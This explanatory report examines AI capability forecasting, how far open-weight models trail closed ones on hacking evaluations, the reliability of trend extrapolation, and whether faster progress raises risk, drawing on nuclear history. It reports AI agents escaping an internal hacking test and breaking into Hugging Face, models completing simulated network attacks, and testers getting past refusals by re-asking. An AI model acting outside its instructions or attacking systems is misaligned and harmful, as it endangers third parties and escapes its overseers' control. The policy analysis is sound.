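The nearest equivalent for AI is the delay before a capability reaches open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it behaves. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private and let customers use the models online. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the models.

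Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months overall. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI matched each open model with the closed model that performed most like it and counted the months between their releases.

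How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the 32-step network attack, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older. AISI gives the network results less weight because they come from few simulations, but they may be more relevant to a real attack, which requires a model to keep working through many steps.

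The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. In tests by AISI and CAISI, it averaged 17 of the 32 steps and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps five months earlier, so this result fits AISI's range. But by then the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

The gap was clearer in a test on 41 recent weaknesses in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The most capable models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Nobody can measure a lag in months until the follower catches up, so these results don't show how long open-weight models will take to match Mythos Preview. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether they will reproduce that jump.

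### Why copying is quicker

Every country that wanted a nuclear weapon had to produce or obtain its own plutonium or enriched uranium. With AI, only one open-weight developer has to catch up with the leading models. It still needs many chips and a lot of data for training, but it can learn from published research and sometimes from the leading models' outputs, which makes catching up cheaper than going first. Once it publishes the weights, others can copy them without repeating the training. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

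AI capability spreads in two stages. It takes months for developers to release an open-weight model comparable to a closed one, but the released model can then reach thousands of users in days. Theft could shorten the first stage because copying a closed model's weights gives the thief the model itself, whereas building a bomb from a stolen design still required plutonium.

Running the models is also cheap. AISI estimates that a network attack using 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro is much less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

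The two kinds of spread aren't fully comparable. A country that tests a nuclear bomb has a working weapon, whereas an open-weight model that matches a closed one on AISI's tests has only been shown to be able to attack simulated, undefended networks. Its users still have to find a target and usually a way in. The nuclear dates also cover only governments, while anyone can download a model, including people who want to defend their own networks. These mismatches could explain a fourfold or fivefold difference in delay, but the actual difference is larger. The second country to test a nuclear bomb did so 49 months after the first, and the fifth did so after 231 months, compared with a delay of four to seven months for AI.

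Developers can't easily reverse the spread of a model once they publish its weights. If they keep the weights private, they can watch for misuse, ban users, improve their safeguards or withdraw the model. After publication, people can keep copies on private computers and train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again.

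Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins, but that the protection might not survive further training.

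## How reliable are forecasts that extend past rates?

Major American weapons take more than a decade to develop on average, so officials have to guess what technology will be able to do long before they need it. The simplest method is to assume that the recent yearly rate of change will continue. Researchers have tested this method on old price records and checked which 1990s predictions about military technology came true.

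### A random walk around a trend

Farmer and Lafond treat progress as a random walk around an exponential trend. Each year the logarithm of performance rises by the usual rate k, plus a random shock that may be positive or negative:

ln Q(next year) = ln Q(this year) + k + shock

An analyst who fits a straight line treats a bad year as a temporary dip and expects the next year to return to the line. In a random walk, the loss is permanent, and the technology resumes improving at its usual rate from the lower level.

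Suppose a forecaster estimates k from m years of data and looks t years ahead. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- Future shocks add up. If the shocks of one year have variance s², those of t years have variance s² × t.
- Past shocks distort the estimate of k. Averaging over m years cuts the variance of the estimate to s²/m, but the forecaster repeats the same mistake in each of the t years, which contributes s² × t²/m.

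Together they give

variance of the forecast error = s² × (t + t²/m)

The table shows the part in brackets:

| Years of data (m) | 3 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 60 |
| 7 | 4.3 | 24 |
| 16 | 3.6 | 16 |
| Unlimited | 3 | 10 |

For a forecast three years ahead, the variance is 3 + 9/2, or 7.5, with two years of data and 3 + 9/7, or about 4.3, with seven. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about a third larger with two years of data than with seven.

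Transistor prices, for example, improved at about 50 per cent a year, with yearly shocks of about 24 per cent. The best forecast for three years ahead is a 4.5-fold improvement. The 95 per cent range is 1.2-fold to 16-fold with two years of data, and 1.7-fold to 12-fold with seven.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past cost data for 53 technologies. At each point in the data, they estimated the rate from the previous five yearly changes in cost and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. The errors grew with time roughly as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the shocks cancel less than independent shocks would. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the formula matched the errors well.

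They also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks. On average, the shock size s is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Forecasts for these technologies are therefore more likely to be wrong by a large factor.

The choice of technologies probably made the method look more reliable in this test. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had shown no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which ones to leave out.

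### What two years of AI results can support

METR estimates that AI time horizons double every 89 days based on about two years of models, or every 196 days based on about seven years. If these rates continued for three years, time horizons would become about 5,000 times as long at the first rate and about 48 times as long at the second. The choice of starting date therefore changes the forecast by a factor of about 100.

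The formula can't determine which trend to use, because it assumes that the rate never changes. Including the older results makes the forecast too low if AI progress permanently sped up in 2024, but leaving them out makes it too high if 2024 and 2025 were just two good years. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts for the 53 technologies kept improving as they used longer records, up to the 16 years they could test properly, even though some of the trends had changed. This is a reason to give the longer AI record some weight, unless there is separate evidence of a lasting change. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 may be such evidence, but some of the gains from training them may be temporary.

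In a random walk, the best estimate of the rate depends only on the first and last points of the record, so if companies released ten times as many models between those two points, analysts would learn more about the size of the shocks but hardly anything more about the rate.

The figure of 7.5 assumes that the forecaster already knows the size of the shocks. If the forecaster has to estimate it from the same yearly data, the expected squared error, measured against that estimate, rises by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 1.5 for seven years of data, and the formula doesn't work for three years or fewer. An analyst with two yearly changes in AI performance would have to estimate the size of the shocks from other technologies or from more frequent measurements.

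### Trends that stop

A forecast based on a long record can still fail if the technology reaches a limit. A forecaster in 1961 had almost 30 years of data showing that American fighters were getting faster, but their top speed soon levelled off.

Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, gives a reason why many trends outlast any single design. A new technology typically improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, but by then another may have begun to overtake it. Computing power per dollar rose fairly smoothly while mechanical calculators gave way to vacuum tubes and then to transistors. In Kott's view, a steady trend depends on such disruptions, because the curve would flatten without them.

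A trend can continue past the limits of one technology only if a successor exists. Engineers replaced the propeller with the jet engine, but nothing comparable has replaced the jet in fighters. A forecaster who extends a trend beyond the limits of today's methods is therefore assuming that someone will invent new ones in time.

### Does it help to know production?

Lafond and colleagues tested whether cumulative production predicts costs better than time does, as it should if costs fall because factories gain experience. They compared the two methods on 51 technologies, again using five yearly changes for each forecast. The forecasts based on production were only slightly better, even though they used the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

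This is because cumulative production usually grows very smoothly. Suppose a factory's yearly output grows by 10 per cent on average, with typical swings of 10 percentage points. The total it has ever made grows at about the same average rate, but with swings of only about two points, because one unusual year changes a large total very little. Cumulative production therefore rises almost steadily with time, and using it instead of the date to make forecasts removes only about 5 per cent of the error that comes from estimating the rate. For solar panels, the two methods gave almost identical forecasts, with prices falling at about 12 per cent a year.

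Both methods seem to do better than asking experts to predict costs. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a test of expert opinion against Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that the formulas based on experience predicted costs better than the experts did. But costs fell faster than every method predicted. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite in their larger sample, where progress was slightly slower than predicted at horizons of more than about 11 years. Forecasts that extend past trends therefore don't seem to be consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic.

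### Did anyone foresee the weapons of 2020?

Military planners also want to know which new kinds of weapon will exist. Kott and Perconti (2018) tested forecasts of this sort in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They searched publications from 1990 to 2000 for descriptions of military technology in 2020 and chose five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, the findings of a US Army project, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, and a novel by an Army intelligence officer.

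From these they took 81 predictions about ground warfare, for example that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. They left out predictions that were too vague to judge or depended on secret information. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so a prediction that a technology "might" exist if research went well became a prediction that it would exist.

Ten senior civilian scientists working for the Army scored the predictions in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A prediction scored 1 if a complete system had passed its tests in any technologically developed country, a company offered one for sale, or armed forces were using one, even experimentally. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti generally adopted the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

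The result depends on what counts as accurate:

- The average score was 0.76.
- 81 per cent of the predictions were at least half true.
- 89 per cent pointed to a line of research that had advanced significantly and was still active.

In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, a summary for the NATO Defense College, Kott and Perconti (2025) put the accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition. They recommended that NATO use such forecasts when planning research.

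The 76 per cent figure is easy to overrate. Kott and Perconti didn't count technologies that nobody predicted, and they recognise this as a serious gap because a surprise can do as much harm as a false prediction. They also had no simple baseline for comparison, and some of the predictions were fairly safe. One was that a tank munition would be laser-guided, but Soviet tanks could already fire laser-guided missiles from their guns in the 1980s.

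The predictions also didn't have to be right about timing, because a weapon that arrived ten years early counted as a success. Kott and Perconti cite a stricter study, in which forecasters named the year of an event and could be off by at most 30 per cent of the time they were looking ahead, or six years for a prediction 20 years ahead. Only 14 per cent of forecasts for 11 years or more met that standard.

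### Why information technology was easier to predict

Kott and Perconti found that predictions about information technologies were more accurate than predictions about physical ones. The 38 predictions about sensors, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare scored 0.87 on average, while the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 0.65. If both kinds were equally predictable, a gap this large would arise by chance 0.4 per cent of the time when half-true predictions count as correct, and 3.5 per cent of the time when they don't.

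Part of the gap comes from how the list was made. Predictions about weapons that fire at targets in direct view scored lowest, averaging 0.50. There were only nine of them, and some contradicted each other. One was that electromagnetic guns would work on aircraft, and another was that they wouldn't be available on any ground or air vehicle. Two more contradicted each other about lasers. At least two of the nine therefore had to be wrong. But two failures out of 43 account for only about five points of the 22-point gap between the groups.

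An earlier review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found the same pattern. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Its author suggested that computing already had steady trends in 1967 that forecasters could extend. Kott and Perconti think the reasons for the gap are far from obvious.

This result is compatible with Farmer and Lafond's finding that faster technologies have larger shocks, because a large error in performance can be a small error in time. If a forecaster overestimates performance by a factor of two, a technology that doubles every two years will make up the difference in two years, while one that doubles every 25 years will need 25. By Farmer and Lafond's averages, a typical yearly shock equals about ten months of progress for a technology improving at 35 per cent a year and about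 18 months for one improving at 2.8 per cent. Predicting that a computer-based capability will exist by 2020 may therefore be easier than predicting how good it will be.

### One forecaster's errors

O'Hanlon wrote his book to challenge the popular 1990s belief that a revolution in warfare was about to happen. People who held this belief often cited Moore's law and argued that rockets, ground vehicles and other equipment were beginning to improve at a similar pace. Some expected light vehicles travelling at up to 200 km/h to replace heavy tanks. O'Hanlon saw no support for this in engine or armour trends. He looked at 29 technologies separately, using basic physics, the research literature and advice from weapons laboratories.

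He sorted them by how much they would change between 2000 and 2020. Moderate change meant an improvement of up to a few tens of per cent, and high change meant perhaps 50 to 100 per cent. Revolutionary change meant that armed forces could do important things they couldn't previously attempt. In 2018 O'Hanlon, in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, graded his own forecasts:

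| Forecast made in 2000 | Technologies | His verdict in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 | Both revolutionary |
| High | 8 | 7 moderate, 1 revolutionary |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 moderate, 2 high |

He was right about computer hardware and software, the two revolutionary technologies, and about most of the slow ones. He concluded that his cautious view had generally held up. But he was wrong about all eight technologies he rated "high". Seven of them, including chemical and biological sensors, improved less than he expected, and robotics improved more.

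He graded 19 of his 29 forecasts as right. Someone who had predicted moderate change for everything would have got 24 right, but would have been wrong about computers and robotics, which mattered most. The number of correct forecasts is therefore a poor guide to how useful a set of forecasts is.

O'Hanlon underestimated robotics because he judged each technology separately. Small, cheap computers went into many kinds of machine at once, and the combination achieved more than he had expected from any one technology. The wars after 2001 also gave the American military strong reasons to use drones. By the time he graded his forecasts, the Defense Department had about 20,000 uncrewed vehicles.

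His other large error isn't in the table. He expected much better computers but didn't foresee how vulnerable they would make the armed forces that relied on them. He thinks this vulnerability may be the most consequential development of the period. A forecaster could have extended every computing trend correctly and still missed it, because it resulted from how military organisations used computers.

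In *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, O'Hanlon says that military technology may change faster in that period than in the previous two decades. He bases this mainly on computers, robotics, cybersecurity and AI, and adds that China and Russia can now afford to compete with Western countries. He gives a smaller role to lasers and other directed-energy weapons, hypersonic missiles and new materials. His later Brookings policy brief, *Military innovation and technological change*, attributes the likely acceleration mostly to cyber technology. It warns that an established power should worry at least as much about paralysing attacks on its own systems as about new ways to attack others.

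His record gives this outlook some support, since he was right about computers last time. But he graded his own forecasts, two years before the period ended. His book also supplied 33 of the predictions Kott and Perconti tested, more than any other source, so the two studies partly cover the same forecasts.

### Forecasts of AI have missed in both directions

AI forecasts can be checked much sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts to predict the best score AI would achieve on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. After seeing later results, the institute concluded that the median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially.

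Forecasters did better on some other tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecasts were about right on tests of AI research and advanced mathematics, and fairly close on tests of computer use and software engineering. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, they were 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters who explained their answers had cited the test's difficulty instead of extending the existing trend.

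Longer forecasts are harder to judge. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2050 as the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. To qualify, a system must outperform nearly all professionals at most of the work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. An underestimate of a programming score is only weak evidence that 2050 is too late, because a system could solve every problem on the test and still be unable to do most jobs.

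The best-known error in the other direction is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than humans within about three years. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later judged that real progress had been slower than in the scenario. They had presented it as one plausible course of events, so this is a milder failure than missing a firm prediction.

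The experts' forecasts were too low on tests where some of them had doubted that existing trends would continue. *AI 2027* assumed that AI would speed up its own development and push progress above the trend, and its forecast was too high. Extending the trend might have been more accurate than either. The two errors also concern different things, since test scores can rise quickly while AI takes over research more slowly than expected. A forecaster therefore can't correct for the experts' caution just by predicting faster progress in every AI forecast.

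## What does faster progress imply about risk?

Even a perfect forecast of AI capability wouldn't tell a government how much danger to expect. People who infer danger from speed usually rely on an argument like this:

1. Capability grows quickly.
2. Laws, institutions and defences respond after a delay of roughly fixed length.
3. More capability therefore arrives before each response, which makes a fast technology more dangerous than a slow one.

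In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, illustrates the second premise by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

### How much changes in five years?

The number of doublings before a response is the delay divided by the doubling time. For a delay of five years:

| Measure | Doubling time | Doublings | Total growth |
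|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and colleagues' score for small arms | 23 years | 0.2 | 1.2-fold |
| Integrated chips | 1.9 years | 2.6 | 6-fold |
| AI time horizons | 4 months | 15 | 33,000-fold |

The division is correct, but it compares doublings of three different things. The small-arms score has an arbitrary scale, and another reasonable scale would give fewer than 0.1 doublings. The figure for chips is an estimate from patents. The AI figure measures the length of tasks. Starting from tasks that take a working week, 15 doublings would produce a system that could complete a task that takes one person about 650 years. Nobody knows what such a task would be, or whether the system would be 33,000 times as dangerous as today's.

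The last row also assumes that growth continues at the same rate for five years, but the evidence for such fast growth covers only about two years. The table shows how outdated a response would be on each scale, but not which technology is most dangerous.

### The delay after 1945

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. In August 1963, 18 years later, it signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty with Britain and the Soviet Union. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, opened for signature in July 1968, 23 years after the test.

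Capability had advanced faster than these responses. By the time of the test ban, the largest yield had doubled eleven times and stopped rising. The treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, so designers continued testing underground.

But the length of the delay depended on how quickly rivals could agree. In June 1946, less than a year after the first test, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Test ban talks later stalled for years, but the three countries signed the ban only ten months after the Cuban missile crisis.

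Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe a similar pattern in the detection of secret nuclear programmes, which has improved in bursts after crises. The discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991 led to a new protocol that gave International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors wider access, but the agency didn't approve it until 1997.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was late but still did some good. Five countries had tested a nuclear weapon by 1968, and only nine have nuclear weapons now. The harm from the delay depended on how quickly the weapons spread as well as how quickly they improved.

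Some responses to AI have been much faster. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test of hacking skill and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, Amodei promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to give outside evaluators the same kind of access to Anthropic that its employees have. By November, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic had begun working with them. That response took four months, which is one doubling of AI time horizons rather than 15. But it was a voluntary step by one company, and Amodei acknowledges that passing laws can take time (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

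### Does twice the capability mean twice the harm?

Harm doesn't have to rise in proportion to a score. Suppose that an AI model has the same chance of success at each of 32 steps, the number in AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, and that one failure ends the attack:

| Success rate at each step | Success rate for the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 0.08 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 3.4 per cent |
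| 98 per cent | 52 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 72 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 97 per cent |

As the success rate for each step rises from 90 to 98 per cent, the attack goes from rarely working to working about half the time. Once that rate passes 99.9 per cent, further improvement can raise the attack's overall success rate by at most three percentage points. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so the jump would be less steep, but a steady rise in skill could still produce a sudden rise in harm followed by a plateau.

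Thresholds like this are a main concern of OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026). It describes a scenario in which AI speeds up research on undersea sensors tenfold by 2030. By 2040, sensors would have advanced as much as they would have in a century at the old rate. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one was first deployed, sensors would be 50 years ahead of where planners would have expected them to be when it retired.

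The danger in this example depends on whether sensors become good enough to find missile submarines, which deter an attack because an enemy can't find them. A tenfold improvement in sensors wouldn't affect deterrence if the submarines stayed hidden, but a much smaller one could weaken it suddenly if it exposed them. The tenfold speedup is an assumption, and Pruet and colleagues don't estimate how close sensors are to finding the submarines.

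A technology that improves slowly can also cross a threshold, and speed mainly affects how much warning people get. Pruet and colleagues point out that the marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough for sailors to work out their longitude, let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. John Harrison spent roughly three decades developing it.

### When defenders improve too

The argument from speed also leaves out what defenders gain from the same technology. AI can search satellite images for signs of secret nuclear sites, and it helps the organisation that monitors nuclear testing to tell explosions from earthquakes. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against other AI systems.

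If attackers' ability grows at a yearly rate a and defenders' ability at a rate d, the ratio between them grows at a − d. Here are three invented cases:

- If both double every four months, the ratio stays the same, although each side improves 33,000-fold in five years.
- If attackers double every four months and defenders every five, the ratio doubles every 20 months and grows eightfold in five years.
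- If attackers double every 23 years and defenders don't improve, the ratio grows 1.2-fold in five years.

Even when attackers and defenders improve at the same rate, defenders are worse off if each advance reaches them later. With a delay of six months and a doubling time of four months, they face attackers 2.8 times as capable as they are. With a doubling time of 23 years, the same delay leaves attackers only 1.5 per cent ahead. This is a sounder argument that faster progress raises risk than the original one, because it compares the two sides on the same scale. But if defenders get new models six months before attackers do, faster progress increases the defenders' lead.

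### Concealment against detection

Allison and Herzog applied this idea to countries that might build nuclear weapons in secret. In their model, P is the level of technology that helps a country hide a programme, such as 3D printing or an AI model that replaces scarce experts. D is the level of technology for detecting one. Both are index numbers without units. P starts at 20 and D at 50, because detectors currently seem to have the advantage. The model has four parts:

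1. Concealment improves smoothly, driven largely by commercial technology. It follows P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5 × exp(−gt)), where g is the growth rate and 120 is a ceiling set by physical limits.
2. Detection improves in steps, because governments and international bodies usually act after a crisis. D rises to 55 in year three and 59 in year seven.
3. The gap between them determines the chance of catching a secret programme, which is 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(0.4 × (P − D))). The chance is 98 per cent when concealment is ten points behind, 55 per cent when the two are level and 12 per cent when concealment is ten points ahead.
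4. Countries start secret programmes at an average rate of one every 20 years. Allison and Herzog based this on ten technically capable countries, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of starting one in any year.

The expected number of undetected programmes, R, is the rate of attempts multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, summed over ten years. The probability of at least one is 1 − exp(−R).

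Allison and Herzog ran the model with three growth rates. They also tried a much larger investment in detection, with upgrades of 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six and sensors that distinguish better between real programmes and false alarms. In another variation, the rate of attempts rises up to fourfold once concealment is far ahead. The table gives the probability of at least one undetected programme in ten years:

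| Initial doubling time of concealment | Ordinary detection | Ordinary detection, more attempts | Better detection | Better detection, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 16% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 76% | 32% | 59% |

Concealment grows five times as fast in the last row as in the first, but with ordinary detection and a constant rate of attempts, the risk only doubles. This is because once concealment is well ahead, almost every programme that can escape detection already does. The risk can't exceed 36 per cent in this version, however fast the technology improves.

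The 76 per cent figure therefore depends on the assumption that countries start more programmes when they expect to escape detection. This is plausible, but Allison and Herzog say they based those settings on "plausibility rather than precedent".

The 0.3 per cent figure depends on when the calculation stops. With better detection and the slowest growth, detectors stay ahead for all ten years, but their lead at the end is only about two points. Under the model's formula, concealment overtakes detection about four months later. The investment delays the danger, and governments would need further upgrades to keep detection ahead.

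Allison and Herzog warn that their index is "not intended as a predictive tool". Nobody can measure P or D, and the seven-month doubling time is based on how fast some AI capabilities were improving, not on evidence about concealment. A country that uses AI to design a better centrifuge must still build thousands of them. The index is more useful for showing which assumptions matter. At moderate growth rates, early improvements in detection greatly reduce the risk. At the fastest rate they reduce it only a little, so Allison and Herzog favour controls on the technology itself and efforts to reduce countries' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

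### The case for slowing down

In his September essay, Amodei treated the speed of AI progress as a hazard in itself because it could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI systems. He argued that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast as before gives his claim of acceleration some outside support.

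His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents, equally prone to act outside its instructions, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He didn't give a calculation for that time frame.

Amodei doesn't think slowing down is always useful. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He compares studying those models for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In his November essay, he still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable,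 but he proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is more cautious. Its 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, warn of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also suggested that society might need time to "harden" against new capabilities.

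The letter doesn't ask for an immediate slowdown, and some signatories have doubts about one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis.

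### Effects that wait for adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute that rapid gains in AI capability imply rapid effects on the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades. They still consider AI important, since by "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet.

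Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, conclude that people needn't "fret as much" about the speed of development, because benefits and risks arise when someone deploys AI. They recommend resilience, the ability to absorb and respond to harm that nobody predicted. They think the technology is more predictable than its social consequences, which makes the job of institutions harder.

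Figures on ordinary work support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow. Workers used generative AI for only 5.7 per cent of working hours in August 2025, according to research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis cited in The National's opinion article *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026). The article welcomes a slowdown because it would give businesses time to catch up, while Narayanan and Kapoor see slow adoption as a reason to worry less about development.

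The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for the claim that risks arise only at deployment, since one of the models involved had not yet been released. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving AI agents tools and a possible route to the internet is a kind of deployment, even inside a laboratory. But then companies can deploy a model long before customers adopt it, so slow adoption by businesses provides less protection.

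Pruet and colleagues ask when a capability will cross a threshold, which resources countries will need to keep up, and how quickly an advantage will spread to others, but they take no position on how fast AI should develop. If computing power becomes a decisive resource, for example, a country without enough chips could fall behind even if the methods are public. The former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig told them that AI's military impact depends mainly on assimilation, because an organisation that can't absorb AI won't benefit from having access to it.

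### Disagreements about facts

Pruet and colleagues think that crossing a threshold could suddenly change the balance between countries. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their essays, summarises one as arguing that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. That essay is about artificial general intelligence, so the two claims don't directly contradict each other, but they lead to different expectations about how much warning governments will get. Better evidence could settle some of these disputes, and tests of particular capabilities against real defences would help more than another general index of AI progress.

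People also disagree about whether the United States would lose its lead over China by slowing down. Amodei opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American companies' computing or research methods would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

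These studies estimate what would happen under policies nobody has tried, but they show why subtracting six months from the American lead is too simple when the follower depends partly on the leader.

### Disagreements about values

People who agree on all the facts could still disagree about how fast AI should advance. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right, a delay of a year or two would mean more deaths from disease. Whether to accept those deaths in exchange for a lower chance of catastrophe depends on how someone weighs probable benefits to sick people against a less certain danger to everyone.

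They might also disagree about who should hold power. Amodei considers it essential that authoritarian states don't build powerful AI first. Narayanan and Kapoor object to drastic measures based on fear of superintelligent AI because they think these would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Someone who fears concentrated power at home more than competition from abroad could accept every forecast in Amodei's essays and still oppose his speed limits.

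### How far does the nuclear analogy go?

People compare AI with nuclear technology for different reasons. Commenting on the employees' letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI likened AI systems that improve AI to a runaway chain reaction, while Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI's mix of benefits and risks to that of splitting the atom. Pruet and colleagues suggest that the early Cold War may be the closest historical parallel, because several powerful technologies forced governments to rethink international security.

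The political comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is more convincing than the physical one. In both cases, rivals have reasons not to slow down alone, and governments depend on technical experts to explain what is possible. But physicists could measure how a chain reaction grows, whereas researchers still don't know whether AI contributes enough to its own development to keep it accelerating.

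Materials and visibility are the most important differences for arms control. Producing plutonium or enriched uranium usually requires large plants or leaves detectable traces, so inspectors concentrate on that stage. Assembling the weapon is much harder to observe because a country can do it in small laboratories. Training a leading AI model also takes a large, visible facility, so governments could monitor data centres in a similar way. But once the model exists, people can copy it and run it elsewhere. Inspectors can find out whether nuclear fuel is missing by counting what is at the reactor, but this kind of check wouldn't reveal a stolen model, because copying it leaves the original in place.

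Civilian and dangerous uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Nuclear power and nuclear weapons share materials and expertise, but a power station and a bomb are different objects, while a single general-purpose AI model may do both civilian and dangerous work without any physical change. Allison and Herzog point out that companies improve their models' mathematics and science because customers pay for those skills, some of which could also help a weapons designer. Limits on dangerous AI capabilities would therefore affect far more businesses than limits on enriched uranium do.

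Nuclear weapons are also weak evidence of how often a new technology changes the world suddenly, because people remember them for how dramatic the change was. Suppose there have been 100 important technologies. If each had a 1 per cent chance of a similar leap, the chance of at least one would be 63 per cent. If each had a 5 per cent chance, it would be 99 per cent. One known leap is therefore unsurprising under either assumption, although a leap in the next technology is five times as likely under the second.

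The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is similarly hard to interpret. If the risk had been 1 per cent a year, the world would have had a 44 per cent chance of getting through 81 years without one. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would have been 92 per cent.
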